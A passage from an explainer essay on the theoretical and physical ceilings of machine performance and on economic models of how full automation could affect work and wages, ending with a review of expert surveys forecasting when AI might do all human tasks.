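The bound applies to every machine that calculates the exact answer by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing the entries. It doesn't cover approximate answers, which are often good enough for neural networks. It limits the number of operations but not the time each one takes, so a faster chip can still finish sooner.

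The methods people had found were already fairly close to this ceiling. For grids with a million rows, the gap between exponents of 2.371 and 2.25 amounts to a factor of about five if both methods have the same fixed overheads. Real overheads differ enormously, and programs in everyday use are further from the limit. OpenAI's paper also derives a minimum of ½ × n^(9/4) multiplications and divisions for a grid with n rows, though its computer-checked proof of the exponent doesn't cover this result. For 1,024 rows the minimum is about 3 million, 1/95 of what Strassen's method uses, but nobody knows whether any method can get near it.

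Another OpenAI proof from November concerns the Fourier transform, which splits a signal such as a sound into its frequencies. The standard method takes about N × log N steps for N samples. Kasanmascheff reports that a circuit that adds weighted values needs at least a constant times N × √(log N) steps. For a million samples, log N is about 20 and its square root about 4.5, so the best possible circuit of this kind would be at most four or five times faster than the standard method, again ignoring overheads.

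For most computing tasks, nobody knows where the ceiling is. Researchers had looked since the early 1970s for a proof that some simple problem needs a circuit that grows faster than its input, Ryan Williams of MIT says in Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026). The step about lists in the matrix proof provided such a proof.

### Questions that take too long, or forever

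For some types of question, no general method can answer every case. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can always tell whether another program will eventually stop or run forever. If someone wrote a checker that was always right, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker would be wrong about that program, so a perfect checker can't exist.

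No program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. People can't either, unless their reasoning does something that no computer can, as Lucas and Penrose believed. This limit differs from the one in draughts, where perfect play can't be improved on, because engineers can always build a better checker that handles some of the programs an earlier one missed. In 2024 an online group finished working out which Turing machines with five states and two symbols ever stop when started on a blank tape. The longest-running one that stops takes 47,176,870 steps. Researchers can go on to six states, then seven, but no single program can settle every size.

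Other problems have a general method that may take too long to be useful. In 3-SAT, a computer must decide whether any combination of yes-or-no choices satisfies a long list of conditions, each involving up to three choices. With 300 choices there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Cleverer methods avoid checking most of them, but until 2026 their worst-case work still grew by at least some fixed percentage with each added choice.

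Computer scientists widely assumed that, for some problems, each added choice must increase the solving time by at least a fixed percentage, a conjecture called the Exponential Time Hypothesis. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each released a proof that it is false. A computer has checked OpenAI's proof in Lean, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*. With the new methods, the percentage that each choice adds to the solving time shrinks towards zero as the problem gets larger.

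The ceiling moved only slightly. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, consider it plausible that no method can solve 3-SAT with n choices in a time such as 2^(n^0.99), which is barely faster than the old conjecture allowed. The new methods also don't help in practice yet. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that one family of them gains nothing on general problems with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ choices, far more than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe.

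A much bigger change is still possible, because nobody knows whether P equals NP, that is, whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. If they can, a fast method for 3-SAT exists.

In 2026, matrix multiplication turned out to be harder than many experts had guessed, and 3-SAT slightly easier. A suspected ceiling is therefore weak evidence about what machines will never do. These limits also describe exact answers in the worst case. A robot that finds a delivery route within 1% of the best, for example, has done well enough for the delivery company.

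### Forecasting the weather

The weather is chaotic, so small measurement errors grow into large forecast errors. If a forecaster's measurements are wrong by 0.1 °C and the error doubles every two days, it reaches 6.4 °C after 12 days, and the forecast is useless. Instruments twice as accurate would add two days of useful forecasts, while instruments a thousand times as accurate would add only 20. A more intelligent forecaster could use the same measurements better but couldn't recover details that nobody measured.

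Forecasts of the real atmosphere are harder to extend, because errors at small scales grow faster. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that this could put a fixed limit on how far ahead forecasts can reach, however fine the measurements. In a standard theory of turbulence, each halving of the smallest feature that instruments can detect adds about 63% as much forecast time as the halving before. If the first halving adds three days, the next two add about 1.9 and 1.2 days, and the total gain never exceeds about eight days.

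Meteorologists commonly put the limit for predicting day-to-day weather at about two weeks. Good computer forecasts are useful for about ten days, while a person with only a barometer and a view of the sky can rarely predict more than a day ahead. Machines have therefore far surpassed unaided people at forecasting and are already most of the way to the limit.

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala, a researcher at the Foundational Research Institute, warns against generalizing from such cases. He accepts that prediction has limits but argues that this doesn't show people are anywhere near them. He cites a 1992 list of professions by how well experts perform. Weather forecasters, accountants and chess masters do well, while stockbrokers, parole officers and clinical psychologists do badly, partly because they get little useful feedback on their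 judgments. A machine with better feedback might do much better at those jobs. But we can't tell from the experts' poor record whether feedback is the problem or whether markets and human lives are hard for anyone to predict, in which case the ceiling itself is low.

Robots can often avoid the problem of chaos by measuring again. The Noetix sprinter, for example, corrects small errors before they grow, so it doesn't have to predict the whole race from the starting line. Chaos limits tasks that require committing far in advance, such as planning next month's harvest, much more than tasks that allow constant correction.

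### Energy, matter and the speed of light

Physical ceilings on handling objects can be quite close to human performance. Suppose a robot has to move a parcel one metre, and accelerating the parcel at more than five times the acceleration of gravity would damage its contents. The fastest safe way is to speed up for half the distance and brake for the other half. This takes 2 × √(d/a), where d is the distance and a is the acceleration, or about 0.29 seconds here. Aime, the man in Figure AI's contest, averaged 2.8 seconds a parcel. A single perfect arm could therefore be at most about ten times as fast as he was, even if it spent no time on grasping. A company could sort more parcels by installing more arms, but floor space and money would then limit it.

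The ceilings on computing are much further away. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature that is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. To compare this with the brain's 20 watts, we have to assume how many operations a brain does each second and how many bits each one erases. Published estimates of the brain's speed range from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second. The number of bits is a guess, and the last row shows how much the result depends on it.

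| Operations a second | Bits erased per operation | Landauer's minimum power | Brain's power as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 100 | 0.03 milliwatts | 700,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 100 | 0.29 milliwatts | 70,000 |
| 10¹⁶ | 100 | 2.9 milliwatts | 7,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 1 | 0.003 milliwatts | 7 million |

On any of these assumptions, a machine could in principle do the brain's computing with thousands of times less power. Today's chips are even further from the limit than the brain is, since an H100 has similar raw speed but can draw 35 times as much power. Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer that could run its steps backwards instead of erasing its intermediate results might use even less energy.

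Physics limits how fast matter can compute. In the 1960s Hans Bremermann combined Einstein's E = mc² with quantum theory and calculated that one kilogram of matter can process at most about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd used a later theorem about how fast a quantum system can change and got about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, four times Bremermann's figure. A 1.5-kilogram computer at Lloyd's limit would be about 10³⁶ times as fast as a brain that does 10¹⁵ operations a second. Nobody knows how to build such a computer, which would have to use all its mass as energy at a temperature of about a billion degrees.

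Exponential growth would close even this gap fairly quickly. A factor of 10³⁶ is about 120 doublings, so if the speed of a 1.5-kilogram computer started at the brain's level and doubled every two years, it would reach Lloyd's limit in about 240 years. Engineers would probably get stuck long before that. Ord notes that the best possible silicon chip and the best possible neural network may both fall far short of what physics allows, and that machines may lack the training data for some skills.

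The speed of light limits how far a robot can be from the computer that controls it. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a message to the opposite side of the Earth and back takes about 0.2 seconds. A computer there would have almost no time to choose a return to a fast table tennis shot.

The speed of light also limits growth in the number of machines. Even if they spread at that speed, the volume they occupied would grow only with the cube of time. A sphere that had been expanding for 100 years would take 26 more to double in volume, and after 1,000 years the next doubling would take 260. The number of machines could keep rising for billions of years, but not exponentially, and it would eventually stop because the universe's accelerating expansion puts most galaxies permanently out of reach.

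### A maximum for intelligence

Speed isn't the same as intelligence, and Hutter's paper asks whether intelligence itself has a ceiling. He and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turned this into a number between 0 and 1:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, such as a person or a program, and μ is an environment, such as a game or a simulated world. V is the reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate.

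Suppose the only two environments were noughts and crosses, with K = 1 and therefore a weight of ½, and guessing coin tosses, with K = 2 and a weight of ¼. An agent that earns 0.8 at the game and 0.5 at guessing scores 0.4 + 0.125 = 0.525. A perfect player earns 1 at the game, but no agent can expect more than 0.5 from guessing a fair coin. The maximum score is therefore 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625, however intelligent the agent.

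A theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest score on the full measure. At each step it considers every environment that fits what it has seen, gives more weight to simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can carry out this calculation exactly, so real machines can only approach AIXI's score.

A change of scale can make the approach to a ceiling look endless, as it did for the robot whose failure rate halved every year. Hutter replaces a chess program's score I with 1/(1 − I), which rises to infinity as the program approaches perfect play. He thinks the original scale is more natural, because a program at 0.999 is only slightly better than one at 0.99. But he accepts that a tiny advantage might decide which of two competing machines survives.

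The maximum exists partly because the definition caps each reward at 1, which limits their weighted total. If the reward were the number of theorems an agent proves, with no cap, there might be no highest score. Scores also depend on the programming language used to measure K. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that this choice can change the ranking of agents so much that they called the measure entirely subjective. Every choice of language still gives a maximum, but no score is a neutral measure of how close people are to it.

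Hutter doubted that people are near the upper limit of intelligence but couldn't rule it out. Dogs are more intelligent than worms, and people more intelligent than dogs, and he saw no sign that the series ends with us. According to Robin Hanson's summary of the paper, *Hutter on Singularity* (Overcoming Bias), Hutter was unsure whether anything could be much more intelligent than a person, as opposed to thinking faster, but he was sure there was a lot of room for improvement overall. Faster thinking would be enough to surpass people at any task with a deadline.

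### Which kind of progress could be unending?

Machines can't do more than 100% of a fixed list of tasks, and their performance on a single task usually can't rise forever either. A noughts and crosses player can't improve after mastering the game, and a parcel sorter can't speed up once moving parcels any faster would break them. A chess machine could keep improving for a very long time, but not forever if it can't grow, because a computer of fixed size and energy has a finite number of possible states. It can therefore run only a finite number of programs, and one of them is the best.

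Given these limits, only the claim that new tasks will keep appearing still holds. Turing proved that no program can settle every question about which programs stop, so mathematics will never run out of new tasks. A machine that had reached the ceiling at every existing task could still take up harder questions of this kind for as long as it had matter and energy.

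## Will people always have something left to do?

An endless supply of new tasks would not guarantee work for people, because machines might do the new tasks too. But even machines that beat people at every task would not necessarily take all the work, because their use would depend on their number, their cost and what else they could be doing, as well as their ability. Economists have modelled economies in which machines still can't do some tasks, and others in which machines can do everything but people keep working.

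### Why hire someone slower?

Comparative advantage is the economic principle that a less productive party can still gain by specialising in the work where its disadvantage is smallest. Suppose a business sorts parcels and folds shirts, and its one robot does both faster than its one employee.

| | Parcels sorted per hour | Shirts folded per hour | Parcels given up for each shirt |
|---|---|---|---|
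| Robot | 1,200 | 60 | 20 |
| Employee | 300 | 30 | 10 |

The robot sorts parcels four times as fast as the employee but folds shirts only twice as fast. If a business has 300 shirts to fold in a ten-hour day, the robot could fold them in five hours and sort 6,000 parcels in the other five, while the employee sorts 3,000, for a total of 9,000. If the employee folds the shirts instead, that takes the whole day, but the robot sorts 12,000 parcels. The business gets more done when the employee folds the shirts, even though the robot folds faster.

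Each hour the employee spends folding saves half an hour of the robot's time. If a second robot would cost $40 an hour to rent, the business will pay the employee up to $20 an hour.

This depends on robots being scarce. Engineers can copy a robot's software for almost nothing, and as factories build more bodies the rental price falls. At the prices that Aschenbrenner's fund estimated, $22 an hour now and $1 at scale, the employee's hour would be worth $11 and later 50 cents, even though the robot had become no faster and the employee no slower. In general, the most that a business will pay is

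highest wage = robot's hourly price × (person's output ÷ robot's output)

where the fraction is for the task at which the person does best compared with the robot. Here it is 30/60, for folding. The employee keeps a comparative advantage in folding at any price, but the principle only determines who should do which task. It puts no floor under the pay.

The textbook version also leaves out every cost of employing someone except the wage. If a worker's floor space costs $2 an hour and a robot could use it instead, nobody will hire a person whose work is worth 50 cents an hour, even at a wage of zero.

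### A remainder that never reaches zero

The robot in that example can do both tasks, but in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones modelled an economy in which machines can't yet do everything. They assume that machines take over a fixed share of the remaining tasks each year. If the share is 10%, machines do 1 − 0.9ⁿ of all tasks after n years. That is 65% after ten years and 99.5% after fifty, but it never reaches 100%.

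The rule is an assumption, and the economists say they don't know enough about automation to derive it from anything deeper. It also leaves people with something to do forever only if tasks are infinitely divisible. On a list of 1,000 separate tasks, about five would remain after 50 years and less than one after 66, so machines would eventually do all of them.

The model is more useful for explaining how a small remainder can hold back a whole economy. It treats tasks as "weak links", which means that doing more of one can't fully make up for doing less of another. A hospital with unlimited blood tests and too few nurses can't treat many more patients. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is below 1 when tasks are weak links. If it is one half, output is

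Y = 1 / (β²/K + (1 − β)²/L)

Here β is the share of tasks that machines do, K is the number of machines and L is the number of workers. Each machine does as much as one worker at any task it can do. Without automation, output is 1 per worker.

Suppose machines do 90% of tasks. Output per worker is 11 with 10 machines per worker, 55 with 100, and 93 with 1,000. It can never exceed 100, however many machines there are, because people still have to do the other 10% of tasks. This limit is higher than the tenfold limit for the ten-step research project because displaced workers move into the remaining tasks and get more of them done.

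Only further automation raises the limit. At 99% automation, the limit is 10,000 per worker. If machines take over 10% of the remaining tasks every year, the limit rises by about 23% a year, so those tasks slow growth at any given moment but never stop it. If automation stalled at 99%, growth from this source would eventually stop.

Weak links could also let people earn most of the income while doing almost none of the tasks. As machines make some goods plentiful, those goods become cheap, and a growing share of spending goes on whatever people still do. Farming's share of the economy, for example, has fallen towards zero even though its output has risen enormously. In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, people's share of tasks shrinks towards nothing but labour still receives about two-thirds of all income. If automation is too fast compared with investment, however, labour's share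 falls to zero.

In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Jones gives an example of weak links from computing. People's desktop computers have 100 million times as many transistors as they did in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times as productive.

The practical importance of the weak links is hard to measure. Jones and Tonetti (2026) fitted a version of the model to American data in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. They calculated that almost none of the growth in business productivity since 1950 would have happened if machines had done only the tasks they already did that year. In their projections, automation speeds up growth surprisingly slowly, with output 4% higher in 2040 and 19% higher in 2060 than it would be at a constant growth rate.

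In one of Jones and Tonetti's scenarios, there are a few tasks that machines never learn. Labour's share of income then rises to 100%, and growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. They call their numbers "very preliminary", and they used ChatGPT to estimate how much of each industry machines had taken over. They also fitted their model to past machines, such as tractors and computers, which spread over decades. If one AI system can learn many jobs at once, growth could speed up much sooner.

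### Inventing work for people

Both models keep the list of tasks fixed. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model (*The Race between Man and Machine*, 2018), researchers can either automate an old task or invent a new one that people initially do better than machines. If new tasks appear as fast as machines take over old ones, the share of work that people do stays constant.

Market forces push automation and the creation of new tasks towards balance. Automation makes labour cheaper compared with what it produces, which makes further automation less profitable and new tasks for people more profitable. Suppose a machine can do an hour of someone's work for $20. When the wage is $30, automating the task saves $10 an hour. If automation elsewhere pushes the wage down to $22, the saving is only $2, and researchers have more reason to look for new work that uses cheap labour.

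Falling wages do much less to slow automation if machines are very cheap. A machine that costs $1 an hour still saves $21 an hour when the wage is $22, and $4 when the wage has fallen to $5. Likewise, in the model, machines end up doing every task if the long-run cost of renting capital is low enough compared with the wage. Otherwise the economy settles into steady growth in which automation and new tasks keep pace.

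In a short brief with the same title, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) wrote that the force was not guaranteed to be strong enough. The balance also depends on the assumption that people are always better than machines at new tasks to begin with. An explainer on OpenMind, a website run by the bank BBVA, points out that labour's share of income stays stable in this model only if new labour-intensive tasks keep arriving. If machines could do each new task on the day it appeared, inventing tasks would create no work for people, and there would no longer be a delay separating "every task in its turn" from "every task at once".

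Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* argues that, so far, new human tasks, many of them in services, seem to have multiplied faster than machines replaced old ones. But past machines could each do only a few things, so displaced workers could move to work that no machine did. We can infer little from that record about a machine that could do the new work too.

### Is there a hardest human task?

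Korinek and Suh (2024) doubt that new jobs consist of new tasks in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. They break work down into very small pieces, such as reading a sentence or recognising that a student is confused. Prompt engineering, the job of writing instructions for chatbots, arrived with generative AI, but defining a goal, drafting text, reading the result and deciding whether to try again are all old skills. If machines can do every small piece, combining the pieces in a new way gives people no advantage.

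In their model, each piece of work has a level of complexity, which they prefer to measure as the amount of computing a machine needs to do it. Machines can do everything below a threshold that rises exponentially as computers improve, like the rising flood in Moravec's metaphor. The outcome for workers depends on whether the complexity of work has an upper limit.

If human tasks have a maximum complexity, the threshold will eventually pass it and machines will be able to do everything. From then on, a worker earns only what a machine earns for the same work. If complexity has no maximum, there will always be tasks above the threshold, and wages may rise forever, but only if the supply of hard tasks is large enough. With the values from Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages eventually stop growing if machines take over more than 18% of the remaining tasks each year. At the 10% rate in the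 earlier example, wages would keep rising.

Wages can also collapse before machines can do everything. The output formula above is a special case of theirs, and the table below applies it to an economy with ten machines per worker.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
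| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

At first automation raises wages, because plentiful machines do part of the work and people concentrate on the rest. After about 70% of tasks are automated, wages fall as people crowd into too few tasks. Once machines can do 10/11 of the tasks, or about 91%, the rest can't keep everyone busy, so some people do work that machines can also do. Competition then holds every wage at the machine's level, even for people whose tasks no machine can do.

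More machines per worker postpone the collapse in wages. With 100 machines per worker, it comes at 99% automation, because having so many machines makes the remaining human work scarcer. Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as depending on a race between automation and the building of more machines. They simulated four versions of the race, taking the deadlines in two of them from a May 2023 forecast by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton.

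| Scenario | What machines take over | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | They grow along with output, which rises about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, with an endless supply of harder ones left | They collapse, then start growing again around year 9 |

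Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do every task people can do. In the last scenario, wages recover because the economy eventually builds so many machines that human work becomes scarce again.

Even an endless supply of hard tasks doesn't keep wages from falling if production also needs something nobody can make more of, such as land or minerals. The shortage limits how many machines are worth building, so automation always eventually outpaces the growth in machines, and wages fall. When Korinek and Suh assumed that such an input earns a tenth of all income in their business-as-usual scenario, wages peaked after about 10 years instead of rising forever.

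Human tasks probably have a maximum complexity. People do all of them with limited brains in limited lifetimes, so no task can require unlimited computing unless machines are hopelessly inefficient at it. But the maximum could be very high. If the complexity of the tasks machines can do doubled every year, a task a million times as complex as today's hardest automated one would take 20 years to automate. Computing power is also an incomplete measure of difficulty, as the delays to Moravec's robots showed.

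### Work that isn't worth automating

*We Won't be Missed* (2025), by Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, begins where the other models end. It assumes that machines can do every kind of work, given enough computing, and that computing grows without limit. Even so, Restrepo concludes that people may keep some jobs.

He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy, delivering goods or advancing science, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work can stay fixed while everything else grows, and his examples include crafts, hospitality and literature. In the long run machines take part in all the bottleneck work. They may never do some of the supplementary work, although they could, because the computing power is more valuable elsewhere.

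Restrepo explains why people and machines can't permanently specialise in different bottleneck tasks, even though comparative advantage might seem to suggest they would. The number of machines keeps growing and the number of people doesn't, so the output of the people's tasks would stay fixed while everything else expanded. The economy would become increasingly lopsided until it became worthwhile to put machines on the people's tasks too.

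Once machines do all the bottleneck work, people and computers stop multiplying each other's output and simply add to it. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output is

Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the amount of computing in the economy, H is the amount that would be needed to replace every worker, and A is the output that a unit of computing produces. A worker whom ten units of computing could replace earns the value of ten units. People who do supplementary work earn less than the cost of replacing them, since otherwise someone would replace them. This is the shirt folder's wage again, with computing in place of the robot.

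Labour's share of income is H/(Q + H), where Q is computing capacity and H is the computing needed to replace all human workers. The share is 50% when Q equals H, 10% when Q is nine times H and 1% when Q is 99 times H, and it tends to zero as computing grows. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second. If replacing each of 8 billion people took 10¹⁶ operations a second, H would be 8 × 10²⁵. With capacity doubling every year, computers would match all human workers in about 16 years and push labour's share below 1% after about 23. These estimates assume software as efficient as a brain, which robots don't yet have.

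Wages don't have to fall when workers' share of income vanishes. Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before any AI existed. If some of them moved to a zone without AI and worked the old way, they would earn the old wages. If the rest of the economy is organised efficiently, their leaving can't increase total output. So what they produced outside the zone, and therefore earned, must have been worth at least as much as the old wages.

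The argument works only if labour and computing are the sole scarce inputs. A zone that needs farmland or electricity must outbid the machines' owners for it. Restrepo accepts this but expects AI to make land and energy more plentiful too. He adds that even if it didn't, wages and land income combined would still rise, but that is no help to a worker who owns no land.

### Objections to a world without bottlenecks

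In *Discussion*, a conference comment on Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) considered the benefit to workers much less certain than he did. His argument compares full automation with none, but today's workers already use machines and would be moving from partial to full automation. In the past, wages in a job have tended to fall when machines took over its most expert parts. The owners of AI might also gain enough political power to change how the economy divides its income, in which case workers might not even receive what they produce.

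They also questioned the assumption of constant returns, under which doubling every kind of work makes people twice as well off. As people get richer, they spend a larger share of their income on services such as health care, education and entertainment. People may also want work for its own sake, as a way to create and learn. If richer customers spend more on the company or performance of other people, labour's share could stay well above zero. Thompson and colleagues mention athletes, whose work needs a human doer, as workers whom computing could hardly replace.

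Their last objection is that the model assumes computing will keep growing. Ordinary processors improved by 52% a year between 1994 and 2003 but by only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. The graphics chips that run AI have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. If computing stays expensive, machines could become capable of a job long before using them is worth the money. Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis of visual inspection tasks that computers could already do, which estimated that employing people would remain cost-effective for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

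The kind of shortage also affects how workers experience the change. If computing is scarce, Restrepo expects machines to take over gradually, which gives people time to move. If the shortage is in software, each breakthrough hits an occupation all at once, while workers whose skills machines still lack can earn a large temporary premium. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, sees a similar premium in the American building trades, where workers on data-centre projects earn about $81,800 a year, 32% more than other construction workers. The building boom would raise their pay even without a threat from robots, so this is weak evidence for the theory.

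### What if hands cost more than minds?

Restrepo assumes that the computing needed to automate a task varies from task to task but is always finite. In a short note, *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, the business school lecturer Bara (2025) considers what happens if physical work takes far more computing to automate than mental work, and if some physical work cannot be automated with any amount of computing.

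The note gives an example with two equally important kinds of work, mental and physical. Replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as replacing an hour of mental work, and the supply of computing grows by about 22% a year. After 11.5 years machines can do all the mental work, and labour's share of income has fallen from 100% to 50%. The share stays there for about 80 years, until there is enough computing to replace the physical workers as well, and is zero by year 100.

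People therefore keep work for longer when machines need a lot of computing to do it, and how much longer depends heavily on how fast the supply of computing grows. If the supply doubled every year instead, machines could do the mental work after about 3 years and the physical work after about 27.

Labour keeps a positive share forever only if the supply of computing has a limit or if no amount of computing can automate at least one essential physical task. Physics does eventually limit how much computing anyone can build, but that limit may be far above what is needed. Bara argues that some physical tasks will resist automation because of energy and real-time constraints in robotics, which is hard to reconcile with human bodies already doing this work on about 100 watts. The factor of ten million is also a rough guess, and more computing alone may not fix robots' trouble with grasping. The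 note is best read as a calculation of how long a large gap would last.

### A wage that doesn't cover the rent

In all of these models, people can usually find some paid work, but not necessarily enough to live on. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares people with horses. Horses can still do useful work, but there are far fewer of them than before the car, because most of the work they could do no longer covered the cost of keeping them. No law of economics guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or sets a minimum for what jobs pay.

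Suppose the shirt folder needs $20 a day to live, of which $12 pays for things that robots could make or do and $8 pays for land, energy and materials. When robots cost $22 an hour, the folder earns $110 for ten hours of work. When robots cost $1 an hour, the folder earns $5 for the same hours. The things robots make or do also become cheaper, so the $12 shrinks to about 55 cents, but the $8 stays the same. Living now costs about $8.55 a day. The folder still has a job and a comparative advantage, but the wage covers less than two-thirds of that cost. If the owners of robots also want the land, the rent goes up and the gap widens.

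If instead only $2 of the $20 went to land, energy and materials, living would cost about $2.80 a day, and the folder would be better off in some ways than many people are now. So the result depends on both the price of robots and how many of people's needs robots can meet cheaply.

*AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025) starts from the record that most economists rely on, in which two centuries of automation have raised average wages and never caused permanent mass unemployment. But those machines replaced people at some tasks and made them more productive at others, and a technology that could replace them at all tasks might break the pattern. Commenters on *AGI will not make labor worthless*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that argues the opposite, agreed that comparative advantage ensures that people have work but not that they earn enough to eat. They thought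 the main disagreement was whether AI would become so cheap and easy to copy that nobody could afford to hire a person instead.

People who can't live on their wages would need income from somewhere else. Restrepo suggests either taxing the owners of computing to pay everyone a basic income, or treating computing as a public resource, like land, and sharing out what it earns. With that income, people could go on cooking, teaching and making music whether or not anyone paid them. But the economy would no longer depend on their work, which is the loss his title refers to. If half of all workers stopped today, the economy would collapse, while in the economy he describes, output would hardly change.

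## When do forecasters expect it, and how reliable have they been?

Economic models describe what would happen if machines could do all human work, but they don't predict when. Most published dates come from surveys of experts, company leaders or trends in computing power. The dates differ by decades, but enough have now passed to check some forecasters' accuracy.

### Four surveys of AI researchers

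*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the largest survey, which Katja Grace and colleagues conducted in October 2023. The 2,778 respondents had all recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The survey defined "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave this a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. "Full automation of labour", the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, reached a 50% chance only in 2116.

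Researchers answered a newer round of the survey in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The new dates, in the last row of the table, come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

| Year asked | Researchers | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 50% chance of full automation of labour | Gap |
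|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The first date hardly moved in the six years to 2022, then moved 13 years closer in about 14 months, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. If forecasters use all the information they have, nobody should be able to predict which way they will revise next, because they would already have made any predictable change. Three revisions in the same direction suggest that AI researchers have been updating too slowly, but three is a small number, and the date for full automation moved later before it moved earlier.

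The dates also depend on the question's wording. Half of the respondents were given fixed probabilities and named the year when each would be reached, while the other half were given fixed years and estimated a probability for each. For high-level machine intelligence, the first group put a 50% chance 17 years away, and the second group put it 34 years away.

Then the team has to combine the answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, separates this into two steps, both of which involve judgement. The team fits a smooth curve to each person's answers, then merges the curves. Suppose three researchers are each certain of a date: 2035, 2045 and 2150. Averaging their probabilities, as Grace and colleagues did, puts the 50% point at 2045, while averaging their dates gives 2077.

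Only about 10% of the researchers invited to the latest round replied. Portfolio reports that the sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. None of the venues specialises in robotics, so most respondents were judging physical tasks without working in that field.

### Why are the two dates so far apart?

The two survey questions are nearly the same, but the forecast dates are in the wrong order. Full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every task in a surgeon's job, including deciding what to do next, so little or nothing would stop them from doing the whole job.

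*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, attributes the later date to the time economic deployment takes after a machine is capable. But both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." Respondents may have considered adoption anyway.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason. They point out that only the first question told people to assume that science would continue without a major disruption. Before the second question, respondents also had to estimate when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then name an occupation that would be among the last. Someone who has just thought of a job that is especially hard to automate will probably give a later date than someone thinking about "tasks" in general.

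The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made the opposite mistake. In 2016 he predicted that within five years computers would read scans better than any radiologist and the profession would disappear. The profession is still growing. According to Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), an opinion piece quoting a June 2026 interview, Hinton admits that he based his idea of the job on one former student, who only read scans and never talked to people.

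The 2042 date is too early if respondents forget parts of a job when they think about tasks, and the 2098 date is too late if they dwell on the hardest job when they think about occupations. The survey can't show which error is larger, so its estimate of when machines will be able to do everything is uncertain by at least half a century, even without counting the possibility that the researchers are wrong.

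### A panel that leaves out physical work

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a survey that collects monthly forecasts from 339 experts in industry, universities and elsewhere. Members of the public also take part, as do superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events.

In April and May 2026, LEAP asked about AGI, which it defined more narrowly than Korinek and Suh did. Its definition required an AI system on sale to customers that beats 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that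 happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance before 2039 and a 75% chance before 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

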